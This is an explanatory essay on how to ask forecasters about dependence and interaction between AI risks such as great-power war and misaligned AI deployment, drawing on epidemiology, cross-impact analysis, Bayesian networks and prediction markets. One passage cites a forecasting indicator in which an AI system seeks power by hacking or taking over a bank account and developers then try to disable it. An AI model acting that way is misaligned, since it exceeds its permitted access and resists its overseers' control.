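# Asking forecasters how AI risks interact: conditional and joint probability questions

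## What is an interaction term, and which questions would reveal one?

In the study of risk, two conditions interact when their combined effect differs from what their separate effects suggest. Epidemiologists have long measured interactions between exposures such as smoking and asbestos by counting how many people fall ill with neither exposure, with one of them, and with both. Researchers who study AI risk have a similar question about much larger dangers, such as a war between great powers and the deployment of a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. An interaction term is a number for how much greater or smaller the danger from both together would be than their separate effects suggest.

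Nobody can get that number by counting, because the catastrophes have not happened. Flood modellers can check their models against flood records. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that modellers of catastrophic AI risk have no such record, and that waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the models. The remaining option is to ask domain experts or skilled forecasters to judge the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues consider this a viable source of data, with precedents in nuclear safety and terrorism studies, but one that is slow, expensive and open to bias.

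### Dependence between war and misalignment

Let W be a war between great powers that begins before 2050, M the deployment of a misaligned AI system before 2050, and U a global catastrophe before 2100. The definitions include dates because a forecaster who imagines a war in 2030 and one who imagines a war in 2090 are answering different questions.

A conditional probability, written P(M|W), is the probability of M on the supposition that W happens. A joint probability, P(W and M), is the probability that both happen. Multiplication connects them:

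P(W and M) = P(W) × P(M|W)

Suppose a forecaster gives war a probability of 20%, and misaligned deployment a probability of 30% if there is a war and 10% if there is none. (All the numbers in this running example are invented.) The joint probability of war and misaligned deployment is then 20% of 30%, or 6%. The overall probability of misaligned deployment is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%.

The questions P(M|W) and P(M|not W) form a conditional pair, and different answers mean that W and M are dependent. If the forecaster had thought them independent, both answers would have been 14% and the joint probability would have been 20% × 14% = 2.8%, less than half the forecaster's actual 6%. Perhaps they expect governments at war to rush systems into service. But dependence means only that learning of one event changes the probability of the other, so a common cause, such as growing hostility between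 states, could also produce it.

People often call this an interaction between war and AI, although it doesn't involve catastrophe. Someone may believe that war makes misaligned deployment far more likely, but that the two together are no worse than the sum of their separate effects. Someone else may think the two events are unrelated but would be disastrous if they happened together. It helps to use "dependence" for the link between the conditions and "interaction" for their combined effect on the outcome.

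Jackson and colleagues write that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. In their example, a language model that helps an attacker write malware will probably also help the attacker evade detection, so success at one step is evidence of success at the other.

### The combined effect on catastrophe

To learn about the combined effect, we have to ask for the probability of U under each of the four combinations of W and M. A forecaster might answer as follows.

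| Probability of catastrophe | No misaligned deployment | Misaligned deployment |
|---|---|---|
| No war | 1% | 4% |
| War | 3% | 10% |

War alone adds 2 percentage points to the baseline of 1%, and misalignment alone adds 3. If the two effects merely added up, the risk with both would be 6%. The forecaster gave 10%, which leaves 4 points that the separate effects do not account for. Write p₁₁ for the risk with both conditions, p₁₀ for war only, p₀₁ for misalignment only and p₀₀ for neither, and the additive interaction term is

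p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ = 10 − 3 − 4 + 1 = +4 percentage points

A positive value makes the combination superadditive.

The same four answers look different in ratios. War alone multiplies the baseline risk by 3 and misalignment alone multiplies it by 4, so if the effects multiplied, the risk with both would be 12%. The forecaster's 10% falls short of that:

(p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁) = (10 × 1) / (3 × 4) = 0.83

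On this scale, a value of 1 would mean no interaction, and 0.83 means that the combination is less than multiplicative. So this forecaster believes, without contradiction, in a negative interaction on this scale and a positive one on another.

Real data on lung cancer show the same pattern as the war example. In the data that VanderWeele and Knol (2014) work through in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, the risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither asbestos nor smoking, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.50% with both. The additive term is +2.99 percentage points and the multiplicative ratio is 0.78.

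The scales often disagree because addition and multiplication predict different risks for the doubly exposed. The multiplicative prediction exceeds the additive one by (p₁₀ − p₀₀)(p₀₁ − p₀₀)/p₀₀. In the running case that is 2 × 3 / 1 = 6 points, since multiplication predicts 12% and addition predicts 6%. The two predictions match only if one of the conditions has no effect by itself. If both have an effect, there must be an interaction on at least one of the scales, and VanderWeele and Knol conclude that reporting an interaction "on some scale" tells the reader only that both exposures matter. Similarly, if a forecasting study reported an interaction between war and misaligned AI without naming the scale, readers would learn little more than that both affect the risk.

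The right scale depends on how the number will be used. Someone deciding where to spend a limited budget needs the additive scale. If the forecaster's answers describe real effects, preventing misaligned deployment lowers the risk of catastrophe by 7 percentage points during a war (from 10% to 3%) and by 3 points in peacetime (from 4% to 1%). Someone comparing ratios would wrongly prioritize peacetime, because misalignment multiplies the risk by 4 in peacetime and by only 3.3 in war. VanderWeele and Knol give a similar example in which clearing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, even though the risk ratio for asbestos is higher among non-smokers.

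There are also reasons to use ratios. VanderWeele and Knol cite comparisons of many meta-analyses in which ratio measures varied less between studies than risk differences did, although they are unsure how much of this is due to statistical power. Ratios are also useful in forecasting because people disagree widely about the baseline. A sceptic who starts from 0.01% and a worried expert who starts from 1% can agree on every multiplier, but their additive terms will still differ by a factor of a hundred.

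The usual advice is therefore to report both additive and multiplicative measures, or better, the risk in every cell, which lets readers compute either measure. Epidemiologists have often failed to do this. VanderWeele and Knol describe a review of 75 studies from leading journals, in which 61% assessed interaction in some form but only one gave an additive measure. Knol and VanderWeele (2012) responded with template tables in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*. Researchers who run forecasting surveys have less excuse for leaving this information out, since they need only print the four answers.

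A forecaster can also give a superadditive answer without believing that war and misalignment act on one another. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a disease that develops only if two independent stages both occur, each with a baseline probability of 1%. One exposure raises the chance of the first stage to 2%, another raises the chance of the second to 5%, and neither affects the other's stage. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% with the first, 0.05% with the second and 0.10% with both. The multiplicative ratio is 1, but the additive term is positive, at 0.04 percentage points, because the disease requires both stages. A catastrophe could easily have the same structure. A misaligned system might first have to gain control of something dangerous, governments would then have to fail to contain it, and a war might damage only the containment.

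A more modest conclusion holds if the four numbers are true effects and not just associations. The risk with both conditions (10%) exceeds the sum of the two single-condition risks (3% + 4%). According to a result that VanderWeele and Knol report, there must be some cases, here at least 3 in 100, in which the outcome would occur with both conditions but not with either one alone.

### From four cells to total risk

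The four conditional probabilities do not yet give the overall probability of catastrophe. That also depends on how likely each combination is. The forecaster's earlier answers imply 6% for war and misalignment together, 14% for war only, 8% for misalignment only and 72% for neither. Weighting each cell accordingly gives

P(U) = 0.72 × 1% + 0.14 × 3% + 0.08 × 4% + 0.06 × 10% = 2.06%

In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of weighted average to show each participant the overall risk implied by their answers for sixteen combinations of events.

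The sum can also be arranged by effect instead of by cell:

P(U) = 1% + 0.20 × 2% + 0.14 × 3% + 0.06 × 4% = 2.06%

The terms here are, in order, the baseline, the separate effect of war times the probability of war, the separate effect of misalignment times its probability, and the additive interaction term times the *joint* probability. The interaction's contribution to the total therefore depends on how closely the forecaster thinks war and misalignment are linked. Here it is 0.24 points. If the forecaster thought the two were independent, with the same overall probabilities of 20% and 14%, the joint probability would drop to 2.8%, the contribution to 0.11 points and the total to 1.93%.

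A second forecaster might agree with all four cells but think the conditions are much less likely, giving 5% for war and, for misaligned deployment, 4% given war and 2% otherwise. The joint probability is then 0.2%, the total risk is 1.17%, and the interaction contributes 0.008 percentage points of that total, one thirtieth of its contribution for the first forecaster. The interaction term is the same for both forecasters, but even a large interaction adds very little to total risk when the two events are very unlikely to coincide. A survey that collects only the four cells cannot distinguish these two forecasters.

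### Update factor and risk ratio

Questions about one condition at a time are much more common. The first forecaster's answers imply a probability of catastrophe of 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 3% = 5.1% given war, and 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.3% given no war. There are two easily confused ways to turn these into a ratio.

The update factor is P(U|W) divided by P(U), here 5.1/2.06, or about 2.5. The forecaster would multiply today's estimate by this factor on learning that the war will happen. The risk ratio is P(U|W) divided by P(U|not W), here 5.1/1.3, or about 3.9, and it compares a future with the war to a future without it. McCaslin and colleagues report the update factor but call it "relative risk", which in epidemiology usually means the risk ratio, so their figures may not be directly comparable with medical ones.

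The update factor and the risk ratio differ because today's estimate already includes some chance of war. If the 5.1% and the 1.3% stay fixed and only the probability of war varies, the risk ratio stays at 3.9 but the update factor changes. It is 3.8 when the probability of war is 1%, and only 1.08 when it is 90%, because the forecaster was already expecting the war. The update factor can never exceed 1/P(W), because P(U) is always at least P(W) × P(U|W). For a war at 20%, that limit is 5. A small update factor can therefore mean either that the event has little effect on the risk or that forecasters already expect it.

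Neither ratio gives the interaction term. The 5.1% for war combines the direct danger of war with the greater likelihood of misaligned deployment during a war, and asking the same pair of questions about misalignment does not separate them. Suppose a third forecaster shares the first one's probabilities for the four combinations but puts the risk of catastrophe at about 0.9% with neither condition, 3.8% with war only, 5.3% with misalignment only and 8.2% with both. Apart from rounding, this person would give the same answers as the first to P(U|W), P(U|not W), P(U|M) and P(U|not M), but their additive interaction term is zero. McCaslin and colleagues ran into this limit when they built their trees. Ratings of single questions were not enough for a tree with several intermediate events, so they then asked about the combinations.

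### How many questions it takes

With two yes-or-no conditions, the full set is seven numbers. Four are the probabilities of catastrophe under each combination of conditions, and three are the probabilities of the combinations themselves (the fourth follows because they must sum to 100%). With n conditions, there are 2ⁿ combinations but only n(n − 1)/2 pairs of conditions.

| Conditions | Pairs | Combinations |
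|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |

With ten conditions, asking about all 45 pairs makes for a long survey, and asking human respondents about all 1,024 combinations is not feasible. A researcher can reduce the number of questions by assuming that no group of three or more conditions has an effect beyond what its members and pairs already account for. On the additive scale, describing the risk of catastrophe then takes 56 numbers (one baseline, ten separate effects and 45 pairwise terms) instead of 1,024. However, the survey can no longer detect a danger that appears only when, say, a war, a misaligned system and a cheap means of making pathogens all coincide.

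Even the pairs may be too many. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling dependencies explicitly can add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose, and they favour models with few parameters because modelling dependencies well takes so much effort. McCaslin and colleagues used only four conditions, but each respondent still had to give a probability for each of the sixteen combinations and a probability of human extinction from AI within each, for a total of 32 entries.

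## Does a higher probability of misalignment given war mean that war causes it?

No, because a conditional forecast describes what someone would believe on learning that a war had broken out, and a war can be evidence of misalignment without contributing to it. Statisticians therefore distinguish this conditional probability, P(M|W), from P(M|do(W)), the probability of misalignment if something forced a war to happen but left the usual causes of war unchanged.

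### How a common cause can double the risk

Suppose that fast AI progress makes AI systems harder to align and also makes war more likely, perhaps because one country fears that its rival will soon be impossible to catch. A forecaster gives fast progress a probability of 30%. The probability of war is 20% with fast progress and 5% without it. The probability of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which this section calls M, is 10% with fast progress and 1% without it. War has no effect on M. These numbers are invented too. Out of 20,000 such futures, we would expect the following.

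| | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress | 1,200 futures, 120 catastrophes | 4,800 futures, 480 catastrophes |
| No fast progress | 700 futures, 7 catastrophes | 13,300 futures, 133 catastrophes |
| All | 1,900 futures, 127 catastrophes (6.7%) | 18,100 futures, 613 catastrophes (3.4%) |

The risk is about twice as high with war as without it, although within each row war makes no difference at all. The doubling arises because 63% of the futures with a war have fast AI progress, against 27% of those without one. Anyone who learns of the war should infer that progress is probably fast, and should raise their estimate from the overall 3.7% to 6.7%. But a government that somehow prevented every war would still face a risk of 3.7%, because it would have done nothing about AI progress:

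P(M|W) = 0.63 × 10% + 0.37 × 1% = 6.7%

P(M|do(W)) = P(M|do(not W)) = 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 1% = 3.7%

A common cause can also produce an interaction term when there is no causal interaction. The example could include a costly AI accident that has a probability of 50% under fast progress and 10% otherwise, and no effect on war or catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe would then be 9.1% given both war and the accident, 5.4% given war only, 6.8% given the accident only and 2.5% given neither, so the additive interaction term would be −0.6 percentage points. If fast progress had a probability of 5% instead of 30%, the term would be +2.3 points. A survey could therefore find a superadditive interaction between two events that have no effect on the risk of catastrophe, separately or together.

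McCaslin and colleagues did not restrict their conditional trees to causal links or ask the experts they interviewed whether the links were causal. In their interview script, they asked for an "updated probability" supposing an event had happened, which is the evidential probability.

### Order, dates and background

Respondents who agree on all the causal questions may still give different answers because they imagine different futures, for example with the events in a different order. If W and M both only have to happen before 2050, P(M|W) includes futures in which a misaligned system causes a catastrophe in 2035 and governments go to war over it in 2036. The dates in the conditional trees study did not guarantee that the indicator came first, because extinction counted at any time before 2100 while some of the indicator questions ran until 2070. A researcher can rule out the reverse order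 by asking about a war that begins before 2035 and a catastrophe between 2035 and 2060, but the question then excludes any catastrophe that the war causes before 2035.

The time windows also group together cases that could carry different risks. "War before 2050" covers a war in 2030 and a war in 2049, and "no war before 2050" covers both a lasting peace and a war that starts in 2051. If war raises the risk by hurrying AI systems into service, a war in 2030 could raise it a great deal, but a war in 2049 may matter less because the important systems may already be running. Respondents have to average over these cases, and they rarely report how.

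Forecasters also make their own assumptions about what else would be true if the condition held. This probably explains an odd result in the conditional trees study, for a question titled "No aligned AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the breadth of human ability). Supposing that there was no aligned AGI by 2070 made the six concerned experts who rated the question more worried about extinction, with an average update factor of 1.5. The eight superforecasters became less worried, with an average factor of 0.8, and this was the only question that had that effect on them on average. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have assumed that a world without aligned AGI would more likely than not have no AGI at all.

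The wording allows that reading. The condition holds unless a single AI system meets four requirements: high scores on a broad set of exam questions, high scores on programming problems, good results on the best available alignment tests, and a survey showing that leading safety researchers are confident it is truly aligned and not deceiving them. The condition therefore holds if nobody builds a capable system, if every capable system is misaligned, or if a well-aligned system exists but researchers can't agree that it is one.

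The two groups could agree about how dangerous these worlds are and still give different answers. Suppose everyone thinks that a world without AGI has 0.2 times today's estimated risk and a world with only misaligned AGI has 3 times that risk. Someone who thinks there is a 79% chance that "no aligned AGI" means no AGI will report an update factor of 0.8, while someone who puts that chance at 54% will report 1.5. These multipliers are hypothetical, and with so few respondents the difference between the groups could be noise. Still, a question that named one of the worlds would have avoided the problem.

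"War" is at least as vague as "AGI". One respondent may picture a week-long naval clash between two nuclear powers, and another a repeat of the Second World War. An expert in the conditional trees interviews proposed a world of misinformation and "chaotic violence", with a war on the scale of the Second World War as the example. The researchers never turned this into a finished question, but they did finish one about biological warfare. It requires a state to have killed at least 100,000 people with a contagious weapon by 2070, AI to have played a major role in developing the weapon, and superforecasters to put their 95th-percentile estimate of deaths from biological weapons in war by 2075 above 500 million. This condition is far more precise, but it includes AI's role in the weapon's development, so a high probability of an AI catastrophe given this war would be little evidence about wars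 in general.

### Wording the question to get at causes

The most direct remedy is for a survey to describe the leading AI systems, the number of companies building them and relations between the great powers on the day before the war, and then ask for the risk of misalignment with and without the war. This would stop respondents from treating the war as evidence that AI had progressed quickly. But their answers would apply only to the world described, and if war is very unlikely in that world, they would have to imagine a strange scenario.

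Asking separately for each level of AI progress gives the researcher more information. The forecaster in the example would answer 10% under fast progress and 1% otherwise, with or without war, so the apparent effect of war would disappear. If war does have an effect, the researcher can average the answers, weighting them by the overall probability of fast progress (30%) instead of its probability given war (63%). But with three yes-or-no background factors, such as AI progress, hostility between states and the strength of regulation, one pair of conditional questions becomes sixteen questions.

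The researcher must also define AI progress as progress before the war. Suppose that war speeds up AI research, raising the probability of fast progress from 30% to 60%, and affects the risk in no other way. War would then cause the risk of catastrophe to rise from 3.7% to 6.4%. But if "fast progress" referred to the whole century, the forecaster would answer 10% given fast progress and 1% given slow progress, with or without war, and the survey would miss the effect.

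A third approach is to word the condition as an intervention: "Suppose that a false radar alarm, unrelated to AI, starts a war between the United States and China in 2032." Such an accident is no evidence about AI progress, so any change in the forecast should reflect the war's effects. However, a war that starts by accident may differ from one that starts over computer chips, and the forecast is hard to score because nobody will stage the accident to test it. It's also unclear whether respondents would follow the instruction. McCaslin and colleagues note that there is little experimental evidence on how best to elicit conditional forecasts of any kind.

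An easier approach is to ask forecasters why their two probabilities differ. Suppose two people both answer 6.7% and 3.4%. One may write that governments at war will skip safety testing, and the other that a war would be a sign of fast AI progress. Only the first explanation describes an effect of war. However, someone has to read and sort the explanations, and people can easily invent a causal story for a number they reached in another way. For war and misalignment, a sensible compromise would be to ask for separate probabilities for different levels of AI progress just before the war, since AI progress is the most obvious common cause, and to request a sentence of explanation.

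### Can conditional markets guide decisions?

The same distinction has divided supporters and critics of futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies using betting markets. In a conditional market, traders get their money back unless the condition is met. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* describes contracts that would let a government compare the probability of war if it moves troops with the probability if it does not. He lists "decision selection bias" as a potential problem, meaning that the decision may itself be informative. A 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, argues that such prices do not measure causal effects and could lead a society that relied on them to make the wrong choice.

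The blogger Dynomight revived the objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). In one example, traders bet on whether there will be a nuclear war if Donald Trump sends the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They will consider the danger of direct combat with Russia, but they will also reason that a president who gives this order is probably inclined to take other risks. The price then overstates the danger of the no-fly zone itself.

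Conditional prices can favor the worse option even when the market makes the decision and no hidden motive can influence it. Dynomight illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organizers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads and cancel the bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B if they expect someone to find out which kind it is before the market closes. That discovery will raise B's price if it always lands heads and lower it if it always lands tails, so they will either collect the dollar or get their money back.

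Changing the payouts doesn't help either, according to a proof by Dynomight. The market cancels all bets when the price is below a certain level, so traders' beliefs about those cases can't affect what they earn, and no payout rule can make them reveal those beliefs.

Bolton Bailey ran a market on the two coins, and traders did bid B far above A until a day before closing, when the organizers revealed what kind of coin B was. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts this result and agrees that, with a random closing date, the price would stay wrong right up to the decision. But he traces the bias to a particular sequence, in which traders set a price, new information arrives and someone then decides. He argues that organizers can avoid the bias by announcing the moment of decision and letting insiders trade. If the date is uncertain, they can hold a new market at each possible date, with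 "wait" as one of the options.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson constructs a case in which following the market would lead a board to keep a chief executive it should dismiss, but he calls it a worst case and finds the problem rare under other assumptions. As a remedy, he suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market would have accepted. This would give good estimates of what happens without a change, but some good policies would be rejected, and estimates of what happens with a change would still be biased. In January 2026, Hanson added a note that the blogger Scott Alexander thought he had a solution.

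Hanson's defence is reasonable for a board that meets on a known date and knows nothing that the market doesn't, but it offers little help with war. Nobody announces years in advance when they will decide whether to start a great-power war, the leaders who start one will know things that forecasters don't, and wars can't be assigned at random. A survey about war in the 2030s follows the sequence that Hanson warns against, with years for new information to arrive between the forecast and the event. Dynomight's advice to keep using conditional forecasts, but to treat them like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to consider sceptically, fits such surveys well.

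### Warning signs and policies

For some purposes the evidential number is the right one. An official watching for signs of danger wants to know how worried to be if war breaks out, and in the common-cause example the answer is 6.7%, even though the war does nothing to cause misalignment. The same number helps in deciding how much to spend on emergency plans for wartime and in calculating total risk, where it doesn't matter why two events coincide.

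McCaslin and colleagues were looking for warning signs, so their questions suited their purpose. One question was whether developers will try to disable an expensive AI system after it has sought power, for instance by hacking or taking over a bank account. When superforecasters supposed that this would happen, their estimates of extinction risk rose by an average factor of 2.4. The attempt would be evidence that such dangerous systems exist, but presumably the forecasters did not think that switching one off makes extinction more likely. A government that forbade developers to disable these systems would increase the risk.

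Someone choosing a policy needs to know how much war itself changes the probability of misalignment. In the example, a peace treaty would do nothing for AI safety. McCaslin and colleagues' plan for forecasting research puts policy questions in a separate stage of "risk mitigation forecasts", after the questions about warning signs. In this stage, experts and skilled forecasters predict which policies would reduce the risk most and what they would cost.

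## What ways of asking about dependence existed before, and which are used for AI risk?

In the 1960s, futurists began asking experts how events affect one another, and decision analysts have since tried correlations, networks and betting markets. AI risk modelers have adopted some of these methods, but most of their models still treat the steps towards a catastrophe as independent.

### Filling in a cross-impact matrix

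Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer invented the cross-impact method in 1966 and used it in a card game, Future, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotion. Each card described an event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and adjusted the probabilities of other events by the amounts printed on the back. In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, programmed a version at the University of California, Los Angeles, so that a computer could play many games and count how often each event occurred.

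*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) sets out the later procedure. Experts choose events, usually between 10 and 40, and estimate the probability of each. Then, for every ordered pair, they answer the question "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" Ten events require 90 answers and 40 require 1,560, and Gordon warns that respondents may well tire before they finish.

The matrix below is part of one Gordon uses to illustrate the arithmetic. Each row gives the new probabilities of the other events if the event on the left occurs.

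| If this occurs | Initial probability | Event 1 becomes | Event 2 becomes | Event 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 25% | – | 50% | 85% |
| Event 2 | 40% | 60% | – | 60% |
| Event 3 | 75% | 15% | 50% | – |

Gordon gives limits for checking each entry against the initial probabilities:

[P(1) + P(2) − 1] / P(2) ≤ P(1|2) ≤ P(1) / P(2)

The probability of event 1 given event 2, for instance, cannot exceed 25/40, or 62.5%, so the 60% in the matrix is acceptable. All six entries pass this test but contradict one another. Row 1 implies a probability of 25% × 50% = 12.5% that events 1 and 2 both happen, but row 2 implies 40% × 60% = 24%. The other two pairs also conflict (21% against 11%, and 24% against 37.5%), so no joint distribution fits the matrix. An expert who kept the 60% in row 2 would have to write 96% in row 1, where the matrix has 50%.

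The expert might reply that the entries describe effects, and that event 2 contributes more to event 1 than event 1 does to event 2. That is a sensible belief, but the entries are then causal judgments, and multiplying them by the initial probabilities does not give the probability that both events occur.

In Gordon's method, a computer simulation turns the matrix into new forecasts. The program picks an event at random, uses a random number to determine whether it happens, adjusts the odds of the remaining events, and repeats until every event is settled. The simulation is run many times, and an event's new probability is the share of runs in which it occurred.

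The order of the draws has a large effect on the results. In an example about the chemical industry, the chance that conventional research will bring declining returns is 20%, or 5% if computers take over much of chemical research. When Gordon makes the computer event certain and runs the simulation, the chance falls only to 13%. This is probably because the program draws the outcome for returns first in about half the runs, so the computer event cannot affect it, and the average of 20% and 5% is 12.5%. The same averaging roughly reproduces all the other changes in Gordon's two tests, so the simulation seems to halve the effects that the experts described.

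### Matrices with a probabilistic meaning

*Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* (Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, 2022) defines a cross-impact as the number of times more likely one outcome becomes when we learn that another has happened. This is the update factor, P(M|W) divided by P(M), and it is the same in both directions. For the first forecaster in the running example, war makes misaligned deployment 2.1 times more likely (30% instead of 14%), and misaligned deployment makes war 2.1 times more likely (43% instead of 20%). Experts therefore answer half as many questions and cannot produce the kind of contradiction found in Gordon's matrix.

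Multipliers can still produce inconsistent probabilities. In *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, Roponen and Salo (2023) invent reasonable-looking multipliers for energy production on an imaginary island, and the joint probabilities for nuclear and renewable power add up to 101.4%. Experts made similar mistakes when Roponen and Salo asked them about the future of 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces. One set of answers implied that stable growth in the industry would make some levels of printing cost more likely and none less likely, which is impossible if the levels cover every case.

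Salo and colleagues would prevent experts from contradicting themselves by having software calculate, before each new answer, the range compatible with the earlier ones. Roponen and Salo allow contradictions and then look for the distribution closest to the experts' answers.

Even a consistent matrix may not determine the most important probability, that of all the events happening together. Suppose that war, misaligned deployment and a cheap means of making pathogens each have a probability of 20%, and that each makes either of the others 1.5 times as likely. Every pair then has a joint probability of 6%. The completed matrix is compatible with any probability of all three from zero, if no more than two ever happen together, to 6%, if the third always happens when any two do.

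The gap widens quickly as the list of events grows. The Finnish study had eleven factors with three possible outcomes each, which makes 177,147 scenarios but at most 495 pairwise multipliers. Where several distributions fit equally well, Roponen and Salo's program tends to produce one in which the scenarios are about equally likely. Salo and colleagues prefer to calculate the lowest and highest risk consistent with the answers. Such bounds seem the better choice for interactions between AI risks, even if they turn out to be very wide, because a single figure for the triple combination would come from the program's defaults rather than from anyone's judgment.

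Some futurists don't use probabilities. In cross-impact balances, experts rate how outcomes influence each other from −3 to +3, and an algorithm keeps only scenarios in which each outcome has at least as much support from the others as its alternatives do. Salo and colleagues point to a published example in which the algorithm kept only 3 of 324 scenarios, and they construct matrices for which it would keep none. Discarding the rest may not matter much in a strategy workshop, but someone assessing risk can't ignore a dangerous scenario just because it is less consistent than another.

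*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, suggests that AI developers use cross-impact analysis for particularly important decisions, for example to understand how competition between companies might develop over the next few years. But it also describes the technique as very complex.

### Asking for a correlation

Engineers and health researchers often need to know how two quantities vary together when they have no data on both, so they have developed several ways of asking experts. Suppose an analyst wants to know how AI companies' research budgets relate to the number of accidents they have.

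- The analyst can ask for the correlation itself, a number between −1 and 1.
- The analyst can ask for a conditional probability, in the form given by Werner, Hanea and Morales in a presentation on expert judgment: supposing that a company's budget is above your median estimate, what is the probability that its accidents are above your median estimate too?
- The analyst can ask for a probability of concordance: if we pick two companies at random, how likely is it that the one with the larger budget also has more accidents?

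For the last two questions, an answer of 50% means no association. If the quantities are jointly normal, an answer of p to either question implies a correlation of sin(π(p − ½)), so 67% implies a correlation of about 0.5.

The analyst then needs a copula, a function that combines the separate distributions of the two quantities into a joint one. *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999) describes a family of copulas in which one parameter sets the strength of the dependence. The analyst chooses the family, and the choice matters for catastrophes because two copulas with the same correlation can give very different probabilities that both quantities will be extreme at once.

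*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared the accuracy of six methods of assessing dependence in two experiments. Asking for the correlation was the most accurate method, and it avoided the mathematically inconsistent answers that some other methods produced. Werner and colleagues note in their presentation that conditional probability was among the least accurate. This is a concern for studies of AI risk that ask forecasters for conditional probabilities.

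Switching to correlations would be hard, however. The highest possible correlation between two yes-or-no events depends on how common each one is. If one event has a probability of 50% and the other 1%, their correlation can't exceed 0.10, even if the rare event never happens without the common one. A respondent who offered 0.3 as a modest correlation would be giving an impossible answer. Concordance is no easier to apply, because respondents would have to compare the twenty-first century with an imaginary second one. So the experiments give some reason to distrust conditional probabilities, but they don't identify a better format for rare, one-off events.

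The conditional questions also get longer as the number of variables grows. In an aviation example that Morales Nápoles gives in *Measuring Experts' performance in assessing dependence*, the expert first judges how likely one variable is to be above its median given that a second one is, and eventually judges the same thing given that six other variables are all above theirs. Morales Nápoles considers eliciting dependence essentially different from eliciting uncertainty about single quantities, and considers the usual measures of performance insufficient for it. If so, a forecaster's excellent record on single questions is only weak evidence that their conditional probabilities are good.

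### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network reduces the number of questions an expert must answer by assuming that some events are independent of each other once the outcomes of certain other events are known. The modeller draws an arrow from each event to those that depend on it directly, and the expert gives a probability for each event under every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it.

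In the earlier example of a common cause, fast AI progress made both war and misalignment more likely. The network has an arrow from progress to each, but none between war and misalignment, so the expert needs to give only five probabilities: one for fast progress (30%), two for war (20% with fast progress, 5% without) and two for a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (10% with, 1% without). These determine the joint distribution, including the 6.7% risk of catastrophe given war, which the expert didn't have to estimate. With ten yes-or-no events, each depending directly on at most two others, 35 probabilities are enough to determine the probability of each of the 1,024 combinations.

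The saving comes from leaving out arrows. If the expert thinks that war itself doubles the risk of misalignment, this network cannot record that belief. Leaving out the arrow from war to misalignment assumes that war has no direct effect, so the network cannot show whether war and AI progress interact. The conditional trees that the Forecasting Research Institute used are simplified Bayesian networks, so their designers also have to choose which links to leave out.

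Roponen and Salo leave part of that choice to the respondents. Their Finnish experts could skip any pair of factors that seemed to provide no significant information about each other, and the program treated skipped pairs as conditionally independent. This let Roponen and Salo calculate the probabilities of all 177,147 scenarios in 3.9 seconds on a laptop. When they instead tried to fit all the scenarios at once, workstations with 16 to 32 gigabytes of RAM ran out of memory at tens of thousands of scenarios.

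Jackson and others proposed using a Bayesian network to estimate whether AI-enabled cyberattacks have crossed a threshold that calls for government action, and Jackson and colleagues later discussed the proposal. Bayesian networks can require many probabilities, since an event with ten direct influences needs 1,024. The arrows in a network also cannot form a loop, but rivalry between states can speed up AI progress, which can make the rivalry worse. A modeller has to spread this loop over time, with rivalry in 2030 affecting progress in 2031 and so on, and each added year brings more questions.

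### Combinatorial prediction markets

Robin Hanson also proposed combinatorial markets, in which traders can bet on events and on the links between them. Researchers at George Mason University built two in the 2010s: DAGGRE, mainly for questions about world politics, and SciCast, for science and technology.

A market of this kind holds a single joint distribution over its questions, and each trade changes that distribution. Suppose the market starts with the first forecaster's numbers, a 20% chance of war and a chance of misaligned deployment of 30% given war and 10% otherwise. A trader thinks the 30% is too low and raises it to 40%. Under Hanson's usual pricing rule, the probability of war and the 10% don't change. The overall probability of misaligned deployment rises from 14% to 16%, and the probability of war given misaligned deployment rises from 43% to 50%. All the answers remain coherent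 because they come from the same distribution.

The trader's winnings depend on the logarithm of the change. If there is a war and a misaligned deployment, the trader gains 0.29 units, from ln(0.40/0.30). If there is a war but no such deployment, the trader loses 0.15 units, and if there is no war, the market cancels the bet. A trader who is right about the 40% can expect to earn 0.023 units if war comes, but only 0.005 units overall, because the probability of war is 20%. If it were 1%, there would be almost no reward for correcting a mistake. For bets on human extinction, no one would be alive to benefit from winning.

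Good overall accuracy in markets like DAGGRE and SciCast is weak evidence that their conditional estimates are accurate. We can score an estimate that supposes a war only if the war happens, so the scores mostly show how well traders predicted single events and links between common events. These markets also had to restrict which questions could depend on which, because calculating with a large joint distribution quickly becomes impractical.

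### Current models of AI risk

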